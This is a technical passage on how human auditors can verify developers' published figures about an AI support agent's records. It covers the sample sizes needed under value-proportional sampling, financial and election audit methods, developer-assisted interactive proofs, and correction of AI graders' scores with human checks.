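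Gouleakis and colleagues avoid this increase by using many weak rounds of checks and tracking the results with a counter. At ε = 5%, a round of 22 checks finds no invalid record in a list that is too inaccurate at most a third of the time. The auditor starts the counter at five, adds one after each round that finds an invalid record, subtracts one after each round that finds none, and stops at zero. While the list is still too inaccurate, the counter tends to rise, and its chance of reaching zero is at most (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. If the audit finds ten invalid records, this procedure takes at most 550 checks, compared with 3,608 for the simple remedy.

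In *strong correction*, the auditor keeps drawing without restarting until people have found a set number of valid records, and only checks that find a valid record are counted. If finding k valid records took M draws, the estimate of the true total is the claimed total multiplied by k/M. This requires on the order of 1/ε² valid records, and Gouleakis and colleagues show that no method can avoid that growth. Their hard case is a list of equal claims, half of them valid. Finding its true total amounts to estimating the bias of a coin, so the two-coin proof applies. At ε = 5%, the normal approximation gives 1,537 checks, about 768 of them on valid tickets. Leaving out the invalid tickets halves the count, but it still grows as 1/ε².

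The two models differ most when the question is which group has the largest total. Gouleakis and colleagues illustrate this with a 2012 promotion in which Walmart let Facebook users vote on which store would host the rapper Pitbull. Pranksters sent him to Kodiak, Alaska. Walmart could have certified the result by checking a sample of the votes for Kodiak alone. If those votes were valid, no other store could have overtaken Kodiak, because removing invalid votes for other stores would only have lowered their totals. Testing a developer's claim that its agent saves the most time on billing questions would likewise require checking only billing tickets, 59 of them at ε = 5%.

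Strong correction can require tens of thousands of checks for the same question. For example, a million records, each worth 1, might be divided into 250,000 groups of four, with one valid record in every group except possibly one, where all four are valid. The largest true group total is then either 1 or 4, and the auditor can detect the exception only by checking records in that group. With fewer than 62,500 checks, some group has less than a one-in-four chance of being checked. If that group is the exception, the auditor cannot estimate the largest total to within a factor below two with even 75% reliability.

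Weak correction looks far better here mainly because its allowance grows with every invalid record, and three quarters of the records on this list are invalid. Neither way of counting measures the human work in an AI audit. A ticket that takes ten minutes to check takes ten minutes whether or not it proves valid, so the relevant measure is the total number of human checks.

### Lists that always contain errors

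AI-written records will rarely all be valid. Suppose that 3% of the claimed minutes are invalid and the auditor wants the total to within 1%. An auditor who uses 299 checks to certify the total will find an invalid ticket in all but about one audit in 9,000. That is the right result because the claim is more than 1% too high, but the auditor still has to correct the list.

If all claims are equal, 30,000 of the million tickets are invalid. Weak correction has to remove about 20,200 of them before the rest make up only 1% of what remains. That is about two thirds of the invalid tickets, so random draws have to cover about two thirds of the list to find them, which takes some 673,000 checks. The version with the counter would continue until people had checked more than 90% of the tickets, because the counter climbs so high in the early rounds. Restarting the 299 checks without the counter would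 end sooner, but only because the small chance of a false pass adds up over thousands of restarts. The list would almost certainly pass while well over 1% of its value was still invalid.

Estimating the invalid share is far cheaper. Call this share r. Each value-proportional draw finds an invalid ticket with probability r, so the variance formula for a failure rate applies. Setting the margin of error, z√(r(1 − r)/n), equal to ε gives

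n ≈ z²r(1 − r)/ε².

For r = 3% and ε = 1%, the formula gives 1,118 checks, with the error measured as a fraction of the claimed total. The same precision takes 1,188 checks if the error is measured against the true total, which is 3% smaller. With about 1,190 checks, then, the auditor can find that the true total is close to 3,880,000 minutes. Weak correction would need hundreds of thousands of checks to reach a similar figure.

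As with the nearly correct claims discussed earlier, if r is about as large as ε, one factor of ε cancels and n is roughly z²/ε, so halving the error only doubles the number of checks. The table compares the cases at 95% confidence, with errors as a fraction of the claimed total.

| Task | ε = 2% | ε = 1% | ε = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certify, when every check is valid | 149 | 299 | 598 |
| Estimate, invalid share equal to ε | 188 | 380 | 764 |
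| Estimate, invalid share 3% | 279 | 1,118 | 4,471 |
| Estimate, invalid share 10% | 864 | 3,457 | 13,829 |
| Estimate, invalid share 50% | 2,401 | 9,604 | 38,415 |

When 1% of the value is invalid, estimating the total to within 1% takes 380 checks, only slightly more than the 299 for a clean certification. Most of the reduction in checks therefore comes from the claim being nearly right. If the list is inaccurate, an auditor who tests the claimed total will quickly reject it, but finding the true total still requires an estimate.

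An auditor who does not know r beforehand can begin with the certification sample and stop if it contains no invalid tickets. Otherwise, the auditor can use the invalid tickets to make a first estimate of r and decide how many more tickets to draw.

An audit that fails to certify a total can still put an upper limit on its error rate. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, taken from an American accountants' guide, lists the highest plausible error rate for a given sample result. For 300 checks, the limit is 1.0% if people found no errors, 2.6% if they found three and 5.2% if they found nine, which is the number expected when 3% of the value is invalid. The auditor who failed to certify the minutes to within 1% could still report, with 95% confidence, that at least 94.8% of them are valid.

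### Claims of zero

The proof allows only for overstated claims, but the concern with harms is usually that they are understated. A developer looks better when its agent saves many minutes and breaks few rules, so an auditor should worry about overstated minutes and understated breaches. Value-proportional sampling never draws a record with a claimed value of zero, so people could check 1,000 correctly marked breaches and find nothing wrong, even if the agent had failed to mark another 4,000.

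Sampling in proportion to claimed value rarely selects records with small claims, and it never selects those with claims of zero. Suppose the developer also reports that staff spent 200,000 minutes repairing the agent's mistakes, but on each of 1,000 tickets the agent entered one minute for a repair that took 100. The true total is 299,000 minutes, about 50% more than claimed. Those tickets hold only 0.5% of the claimed minutes, so 59 draws miss all of them about 74% of the time.

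People can look for unreported breaches by checking a second sample, drawn uniformly from the 999,000 unmarked tickets. If 4,000 of these contain breaches, about 750 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one. Showing that few breaches are missing takes many more checks. To rule out more than 1,000 unreported breaches with 95% confidence, people must check about 2,985 unmarked tickets and find them all clean. To rule out more than 50, which is 5% of the claimed number, they must check about 57,000 and again find no breaches.

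Confirming that the marked tickets are real breaches takes 59 checks at the same ε, so nearly all the checks are of unmarked tickets. The two samples together still need less than a tenth of the 606,000 checks required for an estimate to within 5%, but only if people find no unreported breaches. Splitting the audit in two doesn't require extra checks to keep the same confidence, because the auditor accepts the claim only if both samples contain no errors. A claim that is badly wrong in either direction therefore passes at most 5% of the time.

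A uniform sample works less well for checking total repair minutes than for checking the number of breaches. Each unreported breach adds only one to the count, but a single ticket listed at zero minutes could have required thousands. The auditor therefore needs an outside limit on how many minutes a ticket could be missing.

The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the US regulator for company auditors, warns that sampling recorded items cannot detect an account that is too low because items are missing. The auditor has to sample from a source where the missing items would appear, such as shipping documents for sales that the company never recorded. Customer complaints and refund requests might serve the same purpose for an AI support agent. They could also expose tickets that the developer left off the list.

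### Monetary-unit sampling

Financial auditors call value-proportional sampling *monetary-unit sampling*. Every dollar in an account has the same chance of selection, and the auditor examines the whole invoice that contains a selected dollar. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual Volume 1* (2026), which guides audits of US federal agencies, includes revised examples of the method.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/67* (2023) sets out rules for auditing EU regional and social spending. Auditors may tolerate error of at most 2% of declared expenditure. They must check every item larger than the sampling interval, so that they don't miss one huge claim, and draw the rest in proportion to value. The audited population includes only items with positive values. Zero and negative items form a separate group, for which auditors calculate no error rate. This makes sense for spending because claimants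 gain by claiming too much. The same rule, applied unchanged to a count of AI harms, would leave out every ticket on which the agent reported none.

The regulation's sample size depends on the tolerable error, the error the auditor anticipates, and how much error rates vary from item to item. With the first two written as shares t and a of the total, and with σ as the standard deviation of the error rates, the formula is

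n = z²σ²/(t − a)².

If items are either fully right or fully wrong, σ² is a(1 − a), as in the rule for the invalid share. But the auditor now has to show that the error is below t, so the margin is only t − a. For t = 2% and one-sided confidence of 90%, the formula gives about 36 items if the auditor anticipates an error of 0.5%, 163 for 1% and 971 for 1.5%. An account with an error rate close to the limit therefore takes many checks to clear, even though that rate is low.

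Error rates also handle partly wrong entries. An item overstated by a fifth of its claimed value has an error rate of 20%, instead of counting as wholly invalid. If an AI agent overstated every ticket by exactly that much, certification would fail at the first check, and weak correction would eventually throw out the entire list. An auditor who recorded error rates would find 20% on every ticket checked and could estimate the true total from a few of them.

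In EU audits of programmes with well-rated control systems, auditors may check as few as 50 items. By the (1 − ε)ᵏ formula, if all 50 are clean, the auditor can be only about 64% confident that the error is below 2%. Reaching 95% confidence would take 149 clean items. The regulation permits confidence as low as 60% when auditors have separately examined the control system and found it highly reliable, and requires at least 90% when they have found it unreliable. Someone auditing an AI agent's records could justify such small samples only with comparable evidence about how the agent produces them.

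Under the PCAOB standard, financial auditors project the errors in a sample onto the whole account and compare the result with the tolerable amount, whereas certification stops at the first error. In the standard's example, the account holds $1 million and the auditor tolerates an error of $50,000. A projected error of $10,000 may be reassuring, but one close to $50,000 leaves too high a risk that the real error exceeds the limit. This task falls between checking a total and estimating it, because the auditor estimates the error only precisely enough to decide whether to accept the account.

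### Ballots and machine records

Elections provide the clearest comparison between auditing with and without claims. A *risk-limiting audit* limits the chance that a wrong election result escapes detection, usually to 5% or 10%. According to *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods* (2020), the US National Academy of Sciences and the American Statistical Association have recommended such audits. In *ballot polling*, people read randomly drawn paper ballots and ignore how the machine counted them, while in *ballot comparison*, they check individual ballots against the machine's record of each.

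The number of ballots an audit must check depends on the margin, which is the winner's lead as a share of all ballots. Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2026), in *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests*, state that this number grows as 1/margin² for polling audits and 1/margin for comparison audits. At a risk limit of 5%, the polling formula they use gives about 9,800 ballots for a 3% margin and 88,600 for a 1% margin. Their simulated comparison audits need 263 and 1,020 ballots for the same margins.

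Polling behaves like estimating a rate near 50%. *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (2020) gives sample sizes for the 2016 US presidential election, state by state. BRAVO, an older polling method, would have needed 181 draws in Alabama, where the margin was 28.75%, and 96,608 in Florida, where it was 1.24%. Florida's sample would have been more than 500 times larger than Alabama's, although its margin was only 23 times narrower. The newer Athena method needs about half as many draws in both states, so its sample size grows about as steeply as the margin narrows.

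The argument for comparison is nearly the same as for the 59 tickets. If the machine named the wrong winner, its records must overstate that candidate's lead by at least the margin, averaged over all ballots. A single record can overstate the lead by at most two votes, when the machine records a vote for the opponent as a vote for that candidate. The share of records that are wrong must therefore be at least half the margin. With a 3% margin, that is 1.5% of the records, and 199 matching ballots in a row would be enough to reject the possibility of a wrong winner at 95% confidence. With a 1% margin, it takes 598.

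The simulated audits need more ballots than this because Fuller and colleagues include machine errors in a little over 0.2% of the records. These errors matter more when the margin is small, so the sample nearly quadruples, instead of tripling, as the margin falls from 3% to 1%. If errors were common compared with the margin, the audit could end in a full hand count, much as weak correction ends up requiring checks on most of a bad list. An AI agent with 3% of its entries wrong has more than ten times the error rate of these simulated machines, so its auditor should expect smaller savings than in elections.

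Comparison also places demands on whoever supplies the records. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) notes that the voting system must commit to its tallies so that nobody can adjust them to fit the sampled ballots. Auditors also need to know how many ballots each batch contains. Fuller and colleagues estimate that counting the ballots in every batch by hand would take nearly 14,000 hours in California. They propose drawing batches in proportion to their declared size and counting only those. If every sampled batch matches its declared size, auditors can conclude by the (1 − ε)ᵏ argument that most of the declared ballots are in accurately described batches.

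On its own, this test would rarely sample a batch whose declared size is far below its real size, a weakness of any value-proportional sample. Fuller and colleagues therefore require a rough independent measurement of every batch, such as the weight of the stack, to rule out declared sizes that are more than about 10% wrong. For California at a 3% margin, people would then count about 21,000 ballots instead of 16 million to establish the batch sizes. The comparison sample would grow from 263 ballots to 836, and the whole audit would take about 32 hours. An auditor of AI records could protect against understated claims in a similar way if a trusted log limited how far each true value could exceed the claimed one.

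Comparison takes little work only if every record has its own claim. Where machines report totals for whole batches, people have to count an entire batch to check one claim. Georgia audited its 2024 presidential result this way. The margin was 2.2%, and the audit examined 753,651 ballots. Fuller and colleagues estimate that the reading alone took 5,234 hours. If the developer of the support agent published only 30 daily totals of equal size, the 59 draws would fall on about 26 different days, and people would have to check some 865,000 tickets.

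## The view that developers can do the evaluations and auditors spot-check them

A developer that publishes only totals gives the auditor no individual claims to test. The developer can still supply such claims by having its staff evaluate every record in a sample the auditor picks. The auditor then rechecks a few of the answers. Computer scientists study arrangements of this kind as *interactive proofs*, in which a *verifier* with few resources questions a *prover* who has many and may be lying. Couteau and colleagues apply the idea to AI models, with the developer as prover and the auditor as verifier. In their basic protocols, the number of checks the auditor makes grows only with 1/g, where g is the gap between the error the auditor must accept and the error it must reject. The number of evaluations the developer makes grows with 1/g², so the developer takes over most of the human checks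 rather than eliminating them.

### Answers from the developer, checks by the auditor

Suppose the developer claims that the agent solved the customer's problem on 80% of tickets. The auditor must accept the claim if the true rate is within 1 percentage point of it, and must reject it if the true rate is more than 6 points away. Either verdict is acceptable if the true rate is between those two thresholds. The gap g between the thresholds is 5 points, or 0.05.

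In the simplest protocol, the auditor draws m tickets at random and sends the list to the developer. For each ticket, the developer reports a 1 if the agent solved the problem and a 0 if it did not. The auditor rejects the claim if the average of these answers is too far from 80%. Otherwise, people recheck a random subset of these tickets, and the auditor rejects the claim if any of the developer's answers is wrong. The developer must hand over all its answers before learning which tickets people will recheck, since it could otherwise tell the truth about those and lie about the rest.

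If the true rate is only 73%, honest answers will average about 73%, and the auditor will reject the claim without rechecking anything. To pass the first test, the developer has to report failed tickets as solved, and the auditor can then find these false reports by rechecking.

The number of rechecks needed depends on how many answers must be false. For a closely related protocol, Couteau and colleagues set m at 8 ln(2/δ)/g², which is 11,805 tickets for g = 0.05 and δ = 5%. In a sample that size, the true rate is within g/4, or 1.25 points, of the true rate on the full list at least 95% of the time. The auditor lets the reported average differ from the claim by the permitted 1 point plus g/2, so the average must be at least 76.5%. If the true rate on the full list is below 74%, the true rate in a representative sample is at most 75.25%, so at least 1.25% of the answers, or 148, must be false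 for the average to reach 76.5%. The chance that 239 random rechecks miss them all is just under 5%. Including the chance of an unrepresentative sample, the total chance that a false claim passes is at most 10%.

The table applies the same calculation to other gaps. Its last column is for an auditor who estimates the rate without the developer's help, using Hoeffding's inequality and the same 10% limit.

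| Gap g | Developer's evaluations | Auditor's checks | Auditor's checks without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 2,952 | 119 | 600 |
| 5 points | 11,805 | 239 | 2,397 |
| 2.5 points | 47,218 | 478 | 9,587 |
| 1 point | 295,111 | 1,197 | 59,915 |

At a gap of 5 points, the auditor does a tenth of the work. But if people also produce the developer's answers, the developer and auditor together make about 12,000 human checks, five times as many as the auditor would make alone.

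The auditor needs even fewer rechecks if the developer evaluates more tickets. If the developer's staff evaluated all 1,000,000, the reported average would have no sampling error, and the auditor could insist that it lie within 1 point of the claim. A claim more than 6 points off could pass that test only if at least 5% of the tickets had false answers, and 59 rechecks would be enough. Certifying a list on which every record has a claimed value takes the same number.

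The paper's more elaborate protocols mainly shorten the messages, because the developer sends subtotals instead of every answer. Shorter messages matter little when the answers are 12,000 ones and zeros and each recheck takes a person ten minutes.

The method also works for other figures if they are averages over records. To compare breach rates between two groups of customers, the auditor tests two rates for each group: the group's share of all tickets, and the share of all tickets that belong to the group and contain a breach. If a group makes up only 1% of tickets, the permitted errors must be about a hundred times smaller, unless the auditor can draw tickets directly from that group.

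The method of Couteau and colleagues works less well for minutes saved. It turns an average score into a rate by drawing a random threshold for each record and checking whether the score reaches it. If no ticket can save more than 60 minutes, testing an average of four minutes with a gap of 5% takes about 3,600 rechecks. If a single ticket might save 400,000 minutes, the same formula gives about 24 million rechecks, which is more than the number of tickets. Value-proportional sampling works far better for such lists.

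### What the developer's help cannot reduce

No protocol can reduce the number of checks the auditor must make below the order of 1/g. Couteau and colleagues prove this by starting with a list that the auditor must accept, then altering a random fraction 1.5g of its records, which is enough to make the claim false. The developer answers as if nothing had changed. The auditor can notice only by checking an altered record, and finding one takes on the order of 1/g checks.

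The developer and auditor together must make at least on the order of 1/g² evaluations. If they needed fewer, an auditor working alone could play both parts, make all the evaluations, and tell two nearly equal rates apart with fewer checks than the two-coin proof shows are necessary. Both results assume a list of at least 1/g² records.

An honest developer also has to accept some risk of failing the audit. Couteau and colleagues prove that a protocol in which true claims always pass would require the two sides to evaluate a fixed share of the list, however long it is. Their proof covers claimed rates that are not close to 0 or 1.

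For last month's tickets, drawing a record costs almost nothing, because the auditor can pick ticket numbers from a list that already exists. It costs more when the question is how the agent behaves in general and the auditor has to collect new conversations. Couteau and colleagues therefore count samples separately from evaluations. Suppose that the chance of a wrong verdict may be at most 2δ in either direction, and that the rates the auditor has to tell apart lie between α and 1 − α. The auditor must then collect at least

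α(1 − α)(1 − 4δ)²/(2g²)

fresh samples, however long the two sides talk and however many records they evaluate.

The proof uses two populations, one for which the developer's claim is true and one for which it is false. When the claim is false, the developer sends the same messages an honest developer would send about the other population. The messages therefore don't help the auditor tell which population it faces, so it must rely on the fresh samples alone, as in the two-coin problem.

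With α = 20% and a 5% chance of error in each direction, the formula gives 26 samples for a gap of 5 points and 648 for a gap of 1 point. These minimums are far below the sample sizes in the table, so the result shows how the requirement grows as the gap shrinks but is a poor guide to its size. The auditor still benefits when evaluating records costs more than collecting them. For example, collecting 12,000 conversations may cost little if a system already stores them, but paying clinicians to read them all is expensive.

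The quadratic growth can disappear when rates are close to 0 or 1. If the developer claims that the agent never breaks policy, a single breach refutes the claim. To check this claim, the auditor can use the test for a ceiling on the breach rate, which needs only on the order of 1/g samples and no help from the developer.

The main difficulty is the small gap needed to test published harm rates, which are often close to zero but not zero. An auditor testing a breach rate of 0.1% might want a gap of 0.01 percentage points, a tenth of the rate. The formula then gives an m larger than the number of tickets, so the developer would have to evaluate all 1,000,000. The auditor would still have to recheck about 30,000, because the number of rechecks grows with 1/g, which is 10,000 here.

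### Public seeds and shared audit sets

Artificial test inputs remove the need to collect fresh samples. A *generator* is a program that turns a string of random digits into an invented customer message, and the same string always produces the same message. The developer runs the generator for the full sample, while the auditor runs it only for the messages being rechecked, so the number of times the auditor runs it also grows with 1/g.

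A developer who chose the random strings could pick ones that produce easy messages. Couteau and colleagues propose that the parties first fix the model, the generator, the criteria and the rule for deriving the strings, and then wait for a public number such as a lottery result. A lottery is suitable because anyone able to rig it would normally have a more profitable use for that ability. The public number, or *seed*, determines the messages, but each auditor must still choose the rechecks in secret.

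Once the developer has answered for every message, any number of auditors can recheck the same set. The set can also serve several criteria. For k criteria fixed in advance, it needs

m ≥ 8 ln(2k/δ)/g²

messages. At g = 0.05 and δ = 5%, one criterion takes 11,805 messages, 20 take 21,391, and 100 take 26,541. The developer can reuse the model's replies for every criterion, but not necessarily the human judgments about them. If each of the 100 criteria required its own judgment, the developer's staff would have to make about 2.7 million.

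Sharing a set of human checks can reduce the total number needed, but only across several audits. Five auditors who each estimate a rate alone make 11,985 checks, while the developer and five auditors would make 13,000 with a shared set. With six auditors, the shared set requires fewer checks, at 13,239 against 14,382. This saving depends on the auditors not trusting each other's results, since otherwise they could all use one estimate.

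An audit of generated messages establishes a rate only for generated messages. To extend it to real customers, the auditor needs a limit τ on the *total variation distance* between the two populations, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between them. If τ is 2 points and the audit shows that the rate on generated messages is within 6 points of the claim, the rate among real customers is within 8 points of the claim. The protocols do not provide τ, and estimating it may take many real samples.

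Small groups make this assumption more demanding. For a group that makes up a share β of the generated messages, the rate within the group can differ from the true rate by up to 2τ/(β − τ). With β = 5% and τ = 0.5 points, the difference can reach 22 points. With τ = 2 points, the bound exceeds 100%, so the audit establishes nothing about the group.

For an audit of past totals, the public seed could instead select ticket numbers from the developer's stored records. The tickets would then be real, so no assumption about a generator would be needed, but the developer would have to finalize a complete list before the draw. The framework also assumes that the model is fixed, so it doesn't cover a developer who changes the model after seeing the audit set.

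### When the two sides judge differently

In the simple protocol, a single mismatch is enough to reject the claim. If an honest developer's answers differ from the auditor's on 1% of tickets, 239 rechecks will include at least one mismatch about 91% of the time. Judgments about harm or helpfulness differ far more often than that, so a workable protocol has to allow for disagreement.

Couteau and colleagues describe disagreement with two numbers. On at most a fraction ρ of records, the two sides' scores may differ by any amount, and on the rest they differ by at most γ, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average disagreement is then at most

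κ = ρ + (1 − ρ)γ.

For yes-or-no judgments that match outside the disputed records, γ is 0 and κ equals ρ. Disagreement can make a true claim look wrong by κ and a false one look better by κ, so the gap that the auditor can still use is

η = g − 2κ.

If η is zero or negative, the protocol does not work. For yes-or-no judgments, no other protocol would work when η is negative. Two developers could have true rates 2κ apart while each disagrees with the auditor by at most κ, and the auditor's evaluations would be identical in both cases.

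The protocol for this setting uses a *binary-splitting check*. Suppose the developer reports that six tickets in a sample of eight were solved, but the auditor would find only five. The auditor secretly picks one of the eight. The developer splits the list into two halves and states a subtotal for each, perhaps three and three, and only then learns which half contains the secret ticket. They repeat this with that half until one ticket remains, and the auditor evaluates it.

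The false total is one higher than the auditor's, and the subtotals must add up, so the excess must end up in at least one ticket. The secret ticket has at least a one in eight chance of containing some of the excess, and one eighth is also the difference between the reported and actual averages. Splitting the total into subtotals keeps the messages short. If the developer has already sent an answer for every ticket, the auditor can get the same guarantee by rechecking one at random.

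The auditor repeats this q times and accepts the claim if at most a fraction g/2 of the rechecks produce a mismatch. An honest developer should produce mismatches at a rate of no more than about κ, and one with a false claim at a rate of at least about g − κ. To keep the chance of error in each direction at or below δ, Couteau and colleagues set

q = 24g ln(12/δ)/η²,

rounded up. An auditor who estimated the rate directly, allowing for the same disagreement, would need 2 ln(2/δ)/η² checks by Hoeffding's inequality. Because both formulas contain η², it cancels from the comparison, and the protocol saves checks only if

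g < ln(2/δ)/(12 ln(12/δ)).

At δ = 5%, the limit is about 0.056. Since κ must be less than half of g, the two sides must also disagree by less than about 2.8 points on average. The table gives three cases at this δ.

| Gap g | Disagreement κ | Developer's evaluations | Auditor's checks | Auditor's checks without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1 point | 27,404 | 2,056 | 1,153 |
| 5 points | 1 point | 194,868 | 7,308 | 8,198 |
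| 2 points | 0.5 points | 1,753,805 | 26,308 | 73,778 |

The limit of 0.056 comes from constants that make the proof work, and a sharper calculation gives a result more favorable to the method. In the middle row, if the developer's sample is large enough to make sampling error negligible, an honest developer produces mismatches at a rate of up to 1% and a dishonest one at 4% or more. About 260 rechecks, with up to five mismatches allowed, distinguish these rates with a 5% chance of error in each direction. Estimating a rate near 50% directly takes about 3,000 checks, according to the normal approximation. The developer's help could therefore save the auditor much of the work in this case, although the published guarantee requires 7,308 checks.

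For numerical scores, the paper includes a variant that ignores differences of up to γ. If the scores always differ by up to 0.1 and η is 0.01, the variant reduces the auditor's checks from about 276,000 to 35,000 at δ = 5%. Direct estimation would take about 74,000 checks.

Changing the constants doesn't help when disagreement is large. If a developer's and an auditor's clinicians differed as often as those who judged ChatGPT's mental health responses, κ would be at least 23 points and g would have to exceed 46 points, which is too large for testing almost any published rate. Panels that vote might disagree less, but they would need several judgments per record.

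The auditor also has to know κ before the audit, because the protocol tests the rate under the developer's way of scoring and takes the limit on disagreement as given. If the developer's staff are lenient and the auditor assumes too large a κ, some of that leniency will pass as honest disagreement. Both sides could estimate κ by scoring the same set of records beforehand, but the formulas don't count these extra human checks.

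### Proofs about models, analyses and data

Earlier research on proofs in machine learning studied how to check that a model is nearly as good as any model of its type could be. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) named this task *PAC verification*, after the "probably approximately correct" theory of learning. The verifier can estimate a given model's error rate by ordinary sampling, without a prover. But an error rate of 15% may be excellent for one task and poor for another, so the verifier also needs to know the lowest error rate that any model of the type could reach, which is harder to find.

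A prover can help by showing that every model must make many mistakes. Suppose each model answers "no" below some cut-off on a scale and "yes" above it. Suppose also that 10% of all cases are low on the scale with the correct answer "yes", and another 10% are higher up with the correct answer "no". Wherever the cut-off is, the model gets at least one group entirely wrong, so its error rate is at least 10%. The verifier only has to estimate the sizes of the two groups.

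How much this saves depends on the type of model. A type's *VC dimension*, d, measures its richness as the largest number of inputs that its models can label in every possible combination. Learning a model whose error is within ε of the lowest possible takes on the order of d/ε² examples. For rules built from d cut-offs, Goldwasser and colleagues showed that the number of examples needed for verification grows only as roughly √d, with a guarantee that the error is at most about twice the lowest possible. They also constructed a class of models for which verification takes about as many examples as learning.

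Mutreja and Shafer (2023) proved in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* that the verifier always needs at least on the order of √d/ε² examples. Verification can therefore reduce the dependence on d to √d, but halving ε still quadruples the minimum number of examples. They also extended the task to checking that a result is about as good as a particular algorithm's would be, which suits methods that work well in practice but haven't been proved near-optimal.

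These protocols usually require the prover to answer questions from each verifier. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) replaces this exchange with a published certificate. It covers analyses made up of k questions about a population, where each question may depend on earlier answers. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the developer needs on the order of √k/τ² samples to answer every question to within τ, and publishes the questions with the answers. A user reruns the analysis with the published answers, then tests them all on a single set of on the order of log(k)/τ² samples.

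Users can draw those samples from their own customers. If the certificate passes, the result is valid for that population even if the developer used different data. With k = 10,000 questions, √k is 100 and ln k is about 9. For a single breach rate, k is 1, so a certificate saves no samples. The factor 1/τ² remains in every case.

For a different kind of claim, the number of samples needed does not depend on how many possible records there are. *Verification of Statistical Properties* (Canonne, Polgar and colleagues, 2026) describes how a seller can prove that a dataset differs from uniform noise. The buyer tosses a coin to decide whether to send the seller a real record or a uniformly random one, and the seller guesses which it is. If the total variation distance between the data and noise is 0.9, a seller who knows the data can guess correctly 95% of the time. If it is 0.1, nobody can do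 better than 55%. A few rounds are therefore enough to tell the two cases apart.

The constant-sample protocol works because a seller cannot fake the ability to tell two sources apart. It cannot show that two sources are the same, since a seller could simply pretend not to see a difference, and verifying that data are uniform still takes on the order of √k samples for k possible records. An auditor testing a published total wants evidence that the claim is close to the truth, which this protocol does not provide.

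*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses human judgment most directly. Chen and colleagues treat it as an *oracle*, a source of answers whose inner workings the proof cannot use, and verify the output of a computation that consults it many times. Earlier proposals relied on a debate between two equally capable AI models, at least one of them honest. Chen and colleagues use a single prover, but they require the computation to be *ε-robust*, meaning that its output stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the human answers change.

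In their most efficient protocol for robust computations, the prover uses cryptography to fix all the questions and answers and to show that the output follows from them. The verifier then asks people on the order of 1/ε randomly chosen questions, where ε is the fraction of answers that could change without affecting the output. If the computation tests whether fewer than 10% of a million tickets contain a breach, and the true figure is 5%, then ε is nearly 5%. About 60 human checks would give 95% confidence in the output, which is a yes or no about the 10% limit, not an estimate of the breach rate.

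Chen and colleagues also give the example of a long legal contract in which every passage must be correct. One bad passage changes the verdict on the whole document, so the computation is not robust, and people would have to read nearly all of it.

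## The view that AI graders can replace most human checks

When a developer's staff evaluate 12,000 tickets so that an auditor can recheck 239, the auditor saves time, but people still do most of the work. An AI grader could score all 1,000,000 tickets at a small fraction of the cost. Its scores contain unknown errors, so the usual proposal is to have people check a random sample and use the results to correct the grader's total. The correction works even with a poor grader, but the number of human checks it saves depends on how closely the scores follow the truth.

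### Scores for every record, checks for a few

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gave the standard method its name. The grader scores every record, and people check a random sample. The auditor subtracts the grader's scores from the human values in the sample, averages the differences, and adds the result to the grader's average for all records.

Suppose the grader puts the average saving at 4.4 minutes per ticket over the whole list. On 1,000 randomly drawn tickets, the grader's average is 4.5 minutes and the human average is 4.1. The grader was 0.4 minutes too high on the sample, so the auditor lowers 4.4 to 4.0 and estimates the total at 4,000,000 minutes.

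The average difference in a random sample is an unbiased estimate of the average difference over the full list. The correction therefore removes the grader's bias, whatever caused it, so the method of Angelopoulos and colleagues needs no assumptions about the model that supplies the scores.

A bad grader can still add noise. To limit the damage, the auditor can give the scores a weight λ. In the notation of *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), adapted to a list that the grader has scored in full, the estimated average is

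λḠ + average of (yᵢ − λgᵢ) over the checked records,

where gᵢ is the grader's score for record i, yᵢ its true value and Ḡ the average score over the list. The estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance. Setting λ to 0 ignores the grader, and setting it to 1 gives the simple correction above.

Ḡ involves no sampling, so all the uncertainty comes from the checked records. If σ_y and σ_g are the standard deviations of the true values and the scores, and ρ is the correlation between them, then

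Var(y − λg) = σ_y² − 2λρσ_yσ_g + λ²σ_g².

This is smallest at λ = ρσ_y/σ_g, where it equals σ_y²(1 − ρ²). The formula for relative error under uniform sampling then becomes

n ≈ z²(CV)²(1 − ρ²)/ε².

The table applies it to values with a CV of 1, at 95% confidence.

| Correlation ρ | Share of checks still needed | ε = 5% | ε = 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no grader) | 100% | 1,537 | 6,146 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 1,153 | 4,610 |
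| 0.7 | 51% | 784 | 3,135 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 292 | 1,168 |
| 0.99 | 2% | 31 | 123 |

A better grader reduces the constant, but halving ε still quadruples the number of checks in every row. The saving depends on ρ², so it is smaller than the correlation might suggest. If the ordinary correlation of Claude's time estimates is close to their rank correlation of 0.44, using them would save only about a fifth of the checks.

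With λ fixed at 1, a weak grader makes the estimate less precise. If the scores vary as much as the true values, the variance is 2σ_y²(1 − ρ), which exceeds the variance without a grader whenever ρ is below 0.5. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by choosing λ from the data.

If the question concerns the source instead of a finished list, the graded records are themselves a sample, and their number matters too. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works out how many human checks an evaluator then needs. If human checks alone would require n* records and the grader scores N, Kim's condition rearranges to

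n = N(1 − ρ²)/(N/n* − ρ²).

Suppose an audit using only human checks would require 200 records, and ρ² is 0.7. With 400 AI-graded records, people have to check 93 of them, and with 2,000 they have to check 65. Grading more records cannot bring the number below 60, which is 200 × (1 − 0.7).

Kim also considers graders that do better on some kinds of record than on others. In an example with 500 records of each of two kinds, ρ² is 0.8 for one and 0.3 for the other. If people check a larger share of the second kind, they need 94 checks, compared with 102 if they check the same share of both. The gain from this targeting was at most 12.9% across the cases Kim tried.

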